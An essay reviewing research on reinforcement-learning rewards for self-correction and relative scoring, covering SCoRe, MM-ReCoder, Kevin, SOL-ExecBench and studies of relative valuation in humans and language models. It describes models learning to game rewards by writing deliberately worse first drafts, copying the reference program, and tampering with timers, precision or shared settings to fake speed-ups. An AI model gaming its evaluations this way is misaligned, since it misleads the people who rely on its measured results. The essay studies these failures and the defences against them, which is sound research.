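When a language model earns a reward for improving on its own first draft, training can make the first draft worse. Two research groups reported this in 2026, one training a model to reproduce charts and the other to find parts of objects in images. A 2024 experiment used a far larger improvement bonus but avoided this effect because of how it divided credit between the drafts. A model rewarded for writing fast programs has to beat a reference that someone else wrote, but it can still copy that reference or interfere with the timing.

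### What a first draft is worth

Suppose a policy writes a draft that scores R₁ and a revision that scores R₂, and the training algorithm credits both with the same total:

reward = R₂ + g × R₁ + a × (R₂ − R₁)

The weight g rewards the first draft's own quality, and the weight a rewards improvement. Collecting terms gives

reward = (1 + a) × R₂ + (g − a) × R₁

so the first draft's score has a weight of g − a. If a is larger than g, a worse first draft raises the reward, provided that the revision stays as good. With g = 0 and a = 1, a policy that writes a 7 and submits it again unchanged earns 7. A policy that writes a 3 and then the same 7 earns 11.

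A good draft may also help the policy write a good revision. If each extra point on the draft adds h points to the revision, it changes the reward by (1 + a)h + g − a. Improving the draft then raises the reward only if h is greater than (a − g) / (1 + a).

| g | a | Weight on the first draft | Help needed before a better draft pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 points per point |
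| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | any |
| 1 | 10 | −9 | 0.82 |

A policy that always copies its draft has h = 1, so the change in reward is 1 + g regardless of the size of the bonus, and the policy gains from writing a better draft. Worsening the draft starts to increase reward once the policy can write a good revision after a bad draft. The policy can do this without any skill at correction, by ignoring the draft and submitting as its revision what it would otherwise have written as its draft.

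### Why a bonus of 10 did no damage in SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method that trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to attempt each mathematics problem twice. The reward gave improvement from the first attempt to the second a weight of 10. Between the attempts, the model read a standard instruction saying that there might be an error, whether or not there was one. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

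Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt made both attempts more accurate but did not widen the gap between them, because the policy learned to repeat its first answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage rewarded only the second attempt and used a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the starting model. The policy could then earn more mainly by revising better. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added the bonus to the second:

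reward for the first attempt = r₁

reward for the second attempt = r₂ + 10 × (r₂ − r₁)

Each r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards for the two attempts add up to 11r₂ − 9r₁. If the algorithm had credited the first attempt with that total, a wrong answer followed by a right one would have earned 11, and two right answers only 2.

The bonus did not train the model to worsen its first attempt, because Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The first attempt was trained on r₁ alone, so the weight on r₁ stayed at 1 and the bonus had no effect on it. By the time the policy writes the second attempt, the first is part of the prompt and r₁ is fixed. If the first answer was right, the second attempt earns 1 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one. If the first answer was wrong, it earns 11 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.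 In both cases, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one.

On average, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying r₂ by 11. The subtraction can only change the noise in the updates, although Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress. The larger multiplier gives the second attempt more weight relative to both the first attempt and the KL penalty.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
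|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
| Trained on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

First attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus, as this account predicts. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 test problems, so the size of its benefit is uncertain. A run that multiplied r₂ by 11 and subtracted nothing would show whether the comparison itself helped.

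Kumar and colleagues also tried passing part of the later reward back to the first attempt. With a discount factor of γ, the first attempt's own score then has a weight of 1 − γa. They used γ = 0.8 and a smaller bonus, a = 1, so the weight was 0.2. The policy went back to repeating its answers, and they reported no collapse in first attempts. With the bonus of 10, the same discount would have made the weight −7.

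The same parameters produce both attempts, so training on the second could still have harmed the first indirectly, but there is little sign that it did. In a separate run on programming problems, the model solved 52.4% on its first attempt after training, compared with 53.7% before, a difference of about two problems.

### A small bonus that damaged the first draft

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that redraws a chart from a picture. After its first draft, the model receives the chart its code produced, or an error message if the code failed, and writes a second draft. A program scores each draft from 0 to 1 by comparing features of its chart, such as text, colours and layout, with those of the original.

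Their bonus was a threshold. The policy earned an extra 0.1 if the second draft scored higher than the first, however small the difference, and the algorithm credited both drafts with the total. Tang and colleagues compared several ways of training, with scores shown here out of 100:

| Training | First draft | Second draft | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
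| Second draft's score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| With the bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| With the bonus and a reward for the first draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first draft | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first draft, then second draft's score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Shared first draft, then the bonus and a reward for the first draft | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

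The bonus lowered the first draft's score by 15 points and left the second's almost unchanged. The share of first drafts that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. Broken code explains only part of the drop, because even when both drafts ran, the average gain from first to second rose from 0.21 points to 10.11.

Trial and error is enough to explain the model's poor first drafts, which Tang and colleagues describe as intentional. Writing a bad draft was easier than improving a good one. The bonus is worth 10 points on this scale, while the best method without it produced an average gain of only 0.72 points on charts that ran both times.

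The threshold made even a small bonus a strong incentive to write a worse first draft. If the bonus had been 0.1 times the difference, lowering the first draft's score from 0.82 to 0.67 would have added only 0.015 to the reward. With the threshold, the same drop added 0.1 if the two drafts would otherwise have tied.

### Rewarding the first draft as well

Tang and colleagues then added half of the first draft's score to the reward. This stopped the collapse, and simple arithmetic shows why a broken first draft no longer paid:

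| First draft, then second | Bonus only | Bonus and half the first draft's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, then 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.275 |
| 0, then 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.80, then 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The last row shows that the policy can still increase its total reward by starting with a slightly worse first draft, as long as the draft loses less than 0.2 points, because that loss is smaller than the bonus. The policy doesn't appear to have learned this, since it improved only 2.2% of charts. Perhaps small, reliable flaws are harder to find by chance than code that doesn't run.

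The first-draft reward did not produce real correction either. When both drafts ran, the second was on average 0.03 points worse than the first, and the policy repeated its code more than half the time. The last two rows of the results allow a cleaner comparison because both runs started from a policy that had already learned to correct its work. Further training on the second draft's score preserved most of that ability, but adding the bonus and the first-draft reward almost eliminated it, and the policy repeated its code 81.1% of the time.

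Tang and colleagues trace the repetition to the starting model, whose changes to working code lowered the score by an average of 0.54 points. When a revision is more likely to hurt the score than improve it, resubmitting the same code is the better choice. Rewarding the first draft adds to the problem, because a good idea then earns 1.5 times as much if the policy puts it in both drafts instead of saving it for the second.

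### Sharing one first draft

A better remedy was to stop training the policy on its first drafts while it learned to revise. For each chart, the policy wrote one first draft and then eight revisions of it. The algorithm compared the revisions with each other and updated only their probabilities, so no update rewarded a poor first draft. Repeating the first draft's code also brought no special advantage when another revision did better.

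This taught the policy to improve 14.4% of charts, but it made 8.4% worse. First drafts scored slightly lower than in ordinary training, as expected when nothing rewards them directly. In a second stage, Tang and colleagues trained both drafts on the second draft's score alone, with g and a both set to 0. This produced the best final score of any version, 86.0.

The policy kept writing new first drafts throughout the shared stage, so the revisions had to deal with its current mistakes. A variant that spent half its training on single drafts did worse. It repeated its code 63% of the time and gained 0.05 points on charts that ran both times. The policy apparently needed a long period of training devoted to revision.

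Sharing the draft and SCoRe's division of credit affect the incentive in the same way. The policy's revision has to beat an already written draft, and the size of the improvement does not change how training treats that draft.

### Adding an outside baseline

In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to draw a box around a named part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. The model gives a first answer, criticises it and gives a final answer. The main measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for a box that misses entirely to 1 for a perfect box.

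When the improvement reward depended only on the gap between the model's two answers, the first answer's IoU rose at first, then collapsed towards zero. It did not collapse when the final answer also had to beat an outside baseline, the stored IoU of a separate image model called SAM3.

The published weights show what changed. Write i₁ and i₂ for the IoU of the first and final answers, and b for SAM3's. The full reward contains 2i₁ for the first answer, 2i₂ for the final answer and an improvement term:

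improvement = max(0, 2i₂ − max(2i₁, 2b))

If the final answer is worse than the first, a penalty of 2(i₂ − i₁) applies as well. Without the outside baseline, the improvement reward and this penalty together equal 2(i₂ − i₁) in every case. The total is then

2i₁ + 2i₂ + 2(i₂ − i₁) = 4i₂

and the first answer's net weight is zero. This is the case g = a, where rewarding the first answer exactly cancels the incentive to worsen it.

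Mehrab and colleagues do not clearly say whether the run that collapsed kept the separate reward for the first answer. They present the run as a test of both that reward and the outside baseline, but mention removing only the baseline. If they also removed the reward for the first answer, the total was 4i₂ − 2i₁, so a worse first answer directly increased the total. The table shows the totals when the final answer's IoU is 0.8 and SAM3's is 0.6, leaving out smaller rewards such as those for format and box coordinates.

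| First answer's IoU | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside baseline, first answer not rewarded | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| No outside baseline, first answer rewarded | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Full reward | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A fall almost to zero fits the first row better, since a weight of zero doesn't push in either direction. But a weight of zero also wouldn't have stopped the first answer from drifting once something else had pushed it down.

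The outside baseline restores a positive weight on the first answer by setting a minimum for the score the final answer has to beat. While the first answer is worse than SAM3's, making it worse still does not increase the improvement reward, so the first answer keeps its own weight of 2. Once the first answer matches either SAM3's or the final answer, that protection ends and its weight is zero again, as the last two columns show. If SAM3 finds nothing in an image, b is 0 and the baseline gives no protection. SAM3 was fairly good at this kind of task, with an average overlap of 0.71 on the test images from one of the training sources, so the minimum was probably high for most prompts.

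Mehrab and colleagues suggest that a constant could replace SAM3's score but did not test this. By the formula, a constant of 0.5 would protect first answers up to an IoU of 0.5 on every image, including those where SAM3 fails.

With the full reward, the model revised often early in training and usually improved its answer. Later, its first answers became about as good as its final ones, and it nearly stopped revising. The trained model scored 75.56 when asked for both answers and 75.40 when asked for only one. Training with the revision step still helped, since a model trained without it scored 73.98.

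The end of correction therefore did much less harm here than in the chart experiment. One likely reason is that the chart model got new information between drafts, either its chart or an error message, while the main version of the part-finding model had only its own coordinates to reconsider. In another version, the part-finding model was shown an enlarged crop of its first answer before revising, which raised the score to 76.34.

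### Stored drafts and credit for later success

A developer could also collect first drafts in advance and train the policy only to revise them. The policy can't worsen a stored draft, but it may learn to fix mistakes it no longer makes. Kumar and colleagues saw this with a model trained by imitation on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. It repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. When the two models revised their own programs, SCoRe raised accuracy by 12.2 points, while the imitation-trained model lowered it by 1.8.

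Stored drafts can still help when mixed with new ones. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues added first attempts from the starting model to those from the current policy, and found substantial benefits when training data were limited.

Another option is to reward an early draft for what follows it without subtracting its own score. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, did this for a model that writes programs for graphics chips in several rounds, with test results after each. If the drafts in a series score r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, the first is credited with

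r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 0.16r₃ + 0.064r₄

A first draft that fails but leads to later drafts scoring 0.8, 0 and 1.5 receives a reward of 0.42. Each draft's reward includes its own score in full but only 0.4 times the next draft's score, so if a draft scores one point lower, the next must score 2.5 points higher to break even.

Kevin and a model trained on single drafts each solved 82% of the test tasks when given 16 series of eight drafts. Kevin's best programs were faster, averaging 1.10 times the reference's speed against 0.85 for the other model, with unsolved tasks counted as 0. When each model wrote 128 separate first drafts instead, Kevin was slightly behind, at 0.65 against 0.70. Learning to revise therefore made Kevin's first drafts only slightly worse, a much smaller drop than the collapse in the chart experiment.

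### Copying the reference program

Kevin's individual scores were relative, because they depended on the running time of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored

0.3 + reference time / new program's time

Under this formula, the reference scores 1.3, and an original program that works but runs at half the reference's speed scores 0.8. A model that copies the reference therefore scores higher than one that has learned to write a correct but slow program, even though learning to do that is an early step towards writing a fast one.

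In early experiments with a model of 7 billion parameters, Baronio and colleagues often saw the model call or copy the reference instead of writing its own program. Most of the programs it did write failed, so the copies were probably the only outputs that received any reward. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which strongly reinforced these rare successes. When a copy is the only rewarded output in its group, its advantage is the same for any positive reward, so reducing the reward for copies would not have helped unless it was cut to zero.

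Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model with 32 billion parameters, which could earn rewards without shortcuts from the beginning. It still took a partial shortcut on tasks that combined several operations, rewriting the easy ones and leaving the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers responded with stricter checks that gave a reward of 0 to any program using PyTorch's ready-made operations.

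Better skill alone would not have removed the incentive to copy the reference. Even after training, the fastest program in each series of eight drafts averaged only 0.40 times the reference's speed, counting failed series as 0, so a copy would usually have scored higher. The stepped reward that Dai and colleagues used for similar programs creates a weaker incentive to copy, since a copy of ordinary PyTorch code earns 1, the same as any other correct program that isn't faster.

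Copying the reference leaves it unchanged and guarantees the policy a tie, which is a large advantage if a tie gets a higher reward than honest work usually does. With a reward of 1 for beating the reference by a clear margin and 0 otherwise, a copy would get nothing, but so would a correct program that was nearly as fast as the reference.

### Cheating the timer

A model can also make its own program look faster than it is. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a test of 235 programming problems, for the chip company NVIDIA and ran a team of AI agents on it. The agents worked in rounds and could build on valid programs from earlier rounds. Automated checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

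| Kind of exploit | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than the task required | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 2.5% |
| Reusing saved results instead of recalculating them | 1.6% |

Several rarer kinds made up the rest. The 14.5% figure counts only the exploits that the checks caught, so we can infer little from it about those they missed. It also comes from agents searching for fast programs, not from a training run. Training would have made each successful exploit more likely to recur, whereas Lin and colleagues could discard a bad submission before other agents built on it.

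The listed exploits mainly distort the new program's measured time or change what it computes, and none depends on slowing the reference. But slowing the reference would also raise the speed-up, which is the reference's time divided by the new program's. If both take 12 milliseconds, the speed-up is 1. Making the new program appear to take 6 milliseconds raises it to 2, and so does making the reference take 24.

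A reference program's running time can change even when its code doesn't, because it depends on the settings of the machine and the surrounding software. A new program that runs first may be able to change those settings and slow the reference program down. The paper mill in Maine did something similar when it changed its electricity use during the days that set its baseline.

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they tested agents on similar programming tasks. Their system records the relevant numerical settings and restores them before it times the reference, so a new program can't gain by leaving the reference with slower settings. It also rejects programs that alter prohibited settings, the timer or the reference's code. Tam and colleagues report that agents did try to change shared settings. Such a change could speed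 up the new program through lower precision or slow the reference, so these attempts are not clear evidence that models have learned to sabotage the reference.

Lin and colleagues' system avoids the shared machine state by preparing the reference's outputs and timings separately, then passing them to the process that tests the new program. Measuring the reference once and storing the result gives similar protection, but the stored time becomes misleading if the hardware or software later changes. Measuring the reference again in a clean process is slower but safer.

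Some references are easy to beat without cheating. Tam and colleagues removed eight problems in which algebra makes most of the reference's work unnecessary. A program that uses such a shortcut is correct, but its large speed-up mostly reflects the reference's inefficiency. They also removed three problems whose correct output was always zero or indistinguishable from zero, because a program that did no real work could pass.

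### Scoring against the hardware's limit

Lin and colleagues scored programs partly against the shortest time the chip could allow. They estimated this limit by counting the calculations a task needs and the data it has to move, then dividing each by the chip's maximum rate. The slower of the two sets the limit, T_min. With T for the new program's time and T_b for the time of a good existing program, the score is

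(T_b − T_min) / [(T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)]

A program that matches the existing one scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 milliseconds and the existing program takes 100, a new program that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Comparing a program's running time with the minimum possible gives a better idea of how much room is left for improvement. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a program's speed-up over the PyTorch reference and how close its running time came to that minimum. A program can be 10 times as fast as the reference and still take more than 10 times the minimum.

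No program can change the hardware limit, but the formula also includes T_b, the existing program's running time. If a new program takes 100 milliseconds and slows the existing program from 100 to 200, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This cheating raises the score less than it would raise the ratio, which would double, and the score cannot exceed 1 for a program that respects the limit. Lin and colleagues also kept the existing programs private, which makes them harder to copy.

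A developer could remove the existing program from the reward by using T_min / T, where T_min is the shortest run time the hardware allows and T is the run time of the model's program. For a given task, this differs only by a constant factor from the ordinary speed-up over a reference whose time is fixed and accurately measured, so GRPO would treat the two rewards alike. Using the hardware limit would make the reward harder to manipulate but would not otherwise change what the policy learns.

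The limit also helps catch exploits. A recorded time below it means the measurement, the program or the limit is wrong, and Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. The limit can be wrong because their method uses the size of the data but not the values. If many values are repeated, a program may legitimately skip work that the estimate includes as necessary.

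## What learners rewarded for relative results come to value

A policy that keeps beating its references may have learned to produce good outputs, to produce outputs better than some comparison it represents internally, or to make the measured gap as large as possible. These would lead to different behavior only in situations that training didn't cover. The closest evidence on what learners do then comes from people who learned to choose between symbols for money, and from language models that played similar games.

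### Where the three would differ

Suppose training rewards a policy for writing summaries that beat a stored summary, and the stored ones usually score about 6. The policy represents a comparison if it internally estimates how good the stored summary is and that estimate affects what it writes.

| What the policy learned to produce | No reference | An excellent reference | A reference it can damage |
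|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | Writes as well as it can | Writes as well as it can, even if it will lose | Leaves the reference alone |
| Outputs better than a comparison | Writes well enough to beat the summaries it met in training | Writes better than usual, or gambles if a solid summary would lose | Depends on where the comparison comes from |
| A large measured gap | Hard to predict, because there is no gap to enlarge | Exploits the judge's errors | Damages the reference |

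The middle entry in the last column depends on what the policy compares its work with. If it uses a remembered standard of about 6, damaging the stored summary achieves nothing. If it uses the stored summary in front of it, damaging that summary makes its own the better one, but changing only the recorded score doesn't. A policy that learned to enlarge the measured gap would do either. A test should therefore offer separate opportunities to damage the summary and to change the score.

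What a policy learns from a relative reward probably depends on whether it can observe or change the reference during training. If the reference is fixed and hidden, the policy can raise its reward only by writing better or by exploiting the judge's errors. If the prompt contains the reference, as when a model edits a draft or speeds up a program, the policy can adjust its work to the reference's quality. If the policy can also change the reference, training can directly reward it for widening the gap between the two. The collapse in first-draft quality under an improvement bonus is consistent with this last case, but a narrow habit of starting with broken code would produce the same results on the training task.

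### Values learned in fixed pairs

Psychologists can test whether people have learned how good something is or that it beats the alternative. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) ran this test in three steps with 28 people in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*.

1. People repeatedly chose between abstract symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In some pairs a choice could win €0.50 or nothing, and in others it could lose €0.50 or nothing. One symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of the win or loss, and the other had a 25% chance.
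2. After each choice, people saw the result. For half the pairs, they also saw what the other symbol would have paid.
3. After four sessions with new symbols each time, a surprise test presented the last eight symbols in every possible combination, with no feedback. Most of these combinations were new.

Someone who had learned the average payoffs would do well in the test. Someone who had learned only how each symbol compared with its partner would not, because that comparison leaves out how good the pair was. The table gives the averages in cents:

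| Symbol | Average payoff | Average of its pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wins | +37.5 | +25 | +12.5 |
| Seldom wins | +12.5 | +25 | −12.5 |
| Seldom loses | −12.5 | −25 | +12.5 |
| Usually loses | −37.5 | −25 | −12.5 |

Among the symbols learned with full feedback, people more often chose the one that seldom lost over the one that seldom won, although the first was worth 25 cents less per choice. They had not completely forgotten the absolute payoffs, because they also more often chose the symbol that usually won over the one that seldom lost, although both were equally far above their pair's average.

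Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, also varied the stakes, testing 60 people with amounts of €1 or 10 cents. In the final test, people chose a symbol worth 7.5 cents 71% of the times it appeared, and a symbol worth 25 cents only 41% of the times it appeared. The first had been the better half of a 10-cent pair and the second the worse half of a €1 pair. These rates cover all the combinations in which each symbol appeared, but people also favoured the less valuable symbol when choosing directly between the two. Subtracting the pair's average can explain why people prefer a small loss to a small win. To explain the preference for the 7.5-cent symbol, Bavard and colleagues also had to divide each payoff by the size of the stakes. The best-fitting model mixed absolute and adjusted payoffs.

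Relative learning helps people choose within the original pairs. A person who avoids a loss receives nothing, so a learner that counts only absolute payoffs gets no reward for the right choice. A relative learner compares that zero with an average of −25 cents and counts it as a gain of 25 cents. Palminteri and colleagues' absolute model predicted that people would learn less well from losses than from wins, but they learned equally well from both. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri in which conditions that encouraged relative valuation improved choices in the original pairs but worsened them in new ones. Rats also show relative valuation in such tests, according to Bordeaux Neurocampus, a French research institute.

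The cause of these choices is less certain. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, argue that people give themselves an internal reward for reaching a goal, such as getting the better result in a pair. In one dataset, 75 participants chose the better option in 65% of test choices overall, but in only 40% of choices between the better symbol of a losing pair and the worse symbol of a winning pair. The internal-reward model and a model that rescales payoffs both described the behaviour adequately. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) suggests that people may also pick the better symbol of a pair later partly out of habit, because they chose it more often while learning.

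### Absolute rewards can have the same effect

The relative model in these experiments subtracts the pair's average payoff from each payoff, much as a training algorithm subtracts a baseline from a reward to get an advantage. This resemblance, which Palminteri and colleagues note, matters because the earlier proof that a fixed baseline is harmless concerns only the prompts used in training. The proof can't be used to predict how a policy will choose between options it has never had to compare.

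Suppose a model can use tool A or B on short documents, producing summaries that score 3 and 5 respectively. On long documents it can use C or D, producing summaries that score 7 and 9. The average update in each case depends only on the gap of 2, so training raises the probability of B and D and lowers that of A and C. If the model then has to choose between B and C, it will tend to choose B, although C has produced better summaries. This happens even with an absolute reward and no baseline, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

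A language model may still choose C if it has learned what makes a summary good and can apply this to the new choice. But a preference for B would not by itself prove that a relative reward taught the model relative values. Training on some mixed choices, such as B against C, would give the model direct evidence about how the pairs compare.

### Language models learning from a record in the prompt

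Language models can show the same reversals when they use a list of earlier choices and payoffs in a prompt to make their next choice. This in-context learning does not change the model's parameters, so the results show how a model uses a record of rewards, not how training on those rewards would change it.

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) described eight slot machines to language models, with average payoffs from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. The machines came in four fixed pairs, so the $18 machine was the better one in its pair, while the $21 machine was the worse one in the next pair. By the last learning round, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine in a pair about 99% of the time and Llama 2 70B about 82%. The models then chose between all possible pairs, with every earlier payoff still in the prompt.

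The table shows how often each model chose the machine that paid $3 more in the three new pairs where that machine had been the worse one in its original pair. Each range covers the three pairs, with 30 runs per pair.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of payoffs | 13–17% | 47–53% |
| List stating how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 10–17% |
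| Each payoff on its own line, without round numbers | 80–87% | 43–53% |
| Plain list, with a request to estimate each payoff before choosing | 80–100% | 80–93% |

With the plain list, GPT-4 Turbo made most of its mistakes on close choices. When one machine paid $15 more, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 90% of the time. Stating the comparisons had a much stronger effect on Llama, which then chose the machine that paid $15 more in only 20% of runs.

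Hayes and colleagues' larger study covered five tasks and four models. Adding comparisons to the prompt raised average accuracy in the original sets from 74.6% to 81.5% and lowered it in the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show the same trade-off, but in the models it was modest and varied from one model to another. GPT-4 was already close to perfect on most of the original sets and gained nothing there from the comparisons, while Llama's accuracy in the later test rose slightly.

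The larger study also tested Gemma 7B, which had been trained only to predict text. In the slot-machine task, a chooser who always maximised payoffs would pick the machine with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time. Gemma did so 61% of the time with the plain list and 91% with the comparisons. A model can therefore tend towards relative choices before any reinforcement learning, so finding this tendency in a finished model doesn't show that a relative reward caused it.

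These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Since asking them to estimate payoffs almost removed the bias, newer models that reason before answering may show much less of it, at least on problems where their reasoning includes such an estimate.

### Gains, losses and the wording of a problem

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, as prospect theory predicts for people. Payne gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a choice between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected payoff. Each scenario had one version about gains and another about losses.

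| Scenario | Choice | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Riskiest option | 85.6% | 0.8% |
| Crisis at sea | Moderate risk | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Business merger | Safe option | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Career change | Safe option | 87.2% | 41.6% |

Results in the first two scenarios fit the theory, the merger scenario shows almost no overall effect, and the career scenario shows the opposite effect. In a dispute over a trade route, four of the five models showed no significant difference, and the fifth was more cautious about losses. Payne also gave two of the models purely mathematical versions of the problem, and the effect disappeared.

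The championship result is weaker evidence for prospect theory than its size suggests. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach who cared only about winning would play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, even if they treated losses no differently from gains.

Payne concludes that models pick up these tendencies from the language of the scenarios. The effect disappears in mathematical versions, which fits that explanation better than a general dislike of losses. But the experiment compared finished models without varying their training rewards, so it can't show whether the kinked and curved rewards discussed earlier would teach a model to choose this way.

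### What a comparison can add to a reward

If relative valuation causes mistakes, we might ask why people and animals have it at all. One possibility is that it helps them learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with simulated agents that learned from the reward

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the payoff from the task, Q is the payoff the agent has come to expect from that action, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The weights set how much the agent's reward depends on the payoff, on past expectation and on comparison with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that led to the highest total payoff. They judged every agent by its total payoff, regardless of its own reward.

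Agents with the added terms learned faster and did substantially better in many environments, especially where payoffs were rare or changed over time. Because the search included the ordinary reward (w₂ and w₃ at 0), the best combination could hardly have done worse than that reward, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the fact that there was one.

A simple case shows why comparison can help. Suppose an agent rewarded with r − ρ starts with an estimate of 0 for each of two options and always picks the one with the higher estimate. After each try, it moves that option's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It happens to try the worse option first.

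| Payoffs | Aspiration | Tries of the worse option before the agent settles on the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0 | Never settles on it |
| 3 and 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 and 7 | 100 | 31 |
| 6.9 and 7 | 8 | 23 |

With an aspiration of 0, the payoff of 3 beats the starting estimate, so the agent never tries the other option. With an aspiration of 8, a payoff of 3 gives a reward of −5, so the agent moves on. It ends up with the best option but still receives a reward of −1 every time. The last two rows illustrate the drawbacks that Dubey and colleagues found. Their agents did badly when aspirations were too high, and did not benefit from comparison when the options were too similar.

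The expectation term makes the reward for a good result fall as the agent comes to expect it. With all three weights at 1 and an aspiration of 8, an option with a constant payoff of 7 first gives a reward of 7 + 7 − 1 = 13, which later falls to 6.5. Dubey and colleagues treat this reward as a rough measure of happiness, but that is an assumption of the model and not evidence that such agents feel anything.

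Much of this benefit may not carry over to language models. The simple agent keeps an estimate for each option, and the aspiration helps by making untried options look better than tried ones. The update rule used to train language models keeps no such estimates. Algorithms that subtract a group average also cancel the aspiration exactly. The nearest counterpart is Chung and colleagues' finding that a high baseline can stop a policy from settling too early on a mediocre option.

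Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, give a different reason for relative valuation. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to help people choose well. They assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and that a person can't distinguish two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a person can't detect differences below 0.05. One way of gathering fruit yields 6 kilos on average and another yields 7, and both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilo. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at 0 kilos to 1 at 100 kilos, the two methods differ by only 0.01 in average happiness, and the person can't tell which is better. If happiness is 0 below 6.5 kilos and 1 above it, the averages are 0.31 and 0.69, and the person can easily tell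 that the second method is better.

Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft proves that a single step of this kind is the best design under its assumptions. The step has to move with the person's opportunities, because in a richer place, where the methods yield 36 and 37 kilos, a step at 6.5 kilos would make both methods feel perfect. The best reference point therefore depends on whatever predicts a person's potential, including their own past results and those of their peers.

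Both limits matter to the proof. If people could detect any difference, however small, every increasing happiness function would lead to the same choices. If happiness had no upper or lower bound, evolution could make it steep enough for people to detect any difference.

A judge that rates summaries in whole numbers from 0 to 10 has similar limits, so the argument supports comparing outputs when absolute scores are too coarse. But it supports comparison as a way of measuring, and in Rayo and Becker's model the purpose of measuring is still to get more fruit. As long as the gatherer can't affect the reference point, seeking happiness and seeking fruit lead to the same choice. If past results set the reference point and the gatherer looks ahead, the ratchet effect can make them lead to different choices.

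### An experiment that would tell them apart

Training experiments have come close to testing what relative rewards teach. Shen et al. and Fu et al. compared models trained with and without a reference in the reward. But the reference was used only to calculate the reward, so the models did not see a rival answer, and the tests measured which model wrote better answers to ordinary prompts. A decisive experiment would show the model the reference during training, then test the model when the reference is removed, when it is varied and when it can be damaged.

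It could train copies of one model on the same summarising tasks, with the same judge and algorithm and several runs of each version:

| Version | Reward | What the policy sees or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | σ(r − 6) | Sees a reference summary that doesn't affect the reward |
| Hidden reference | σ(r − r_ref) | Sees no reference |
| Visible reference | σ(r − r_ref) | Sees the reference but can't change it |
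| Movable reference | σ(r − r_ref) | Sees the reference and can edit it before the judge scores it |

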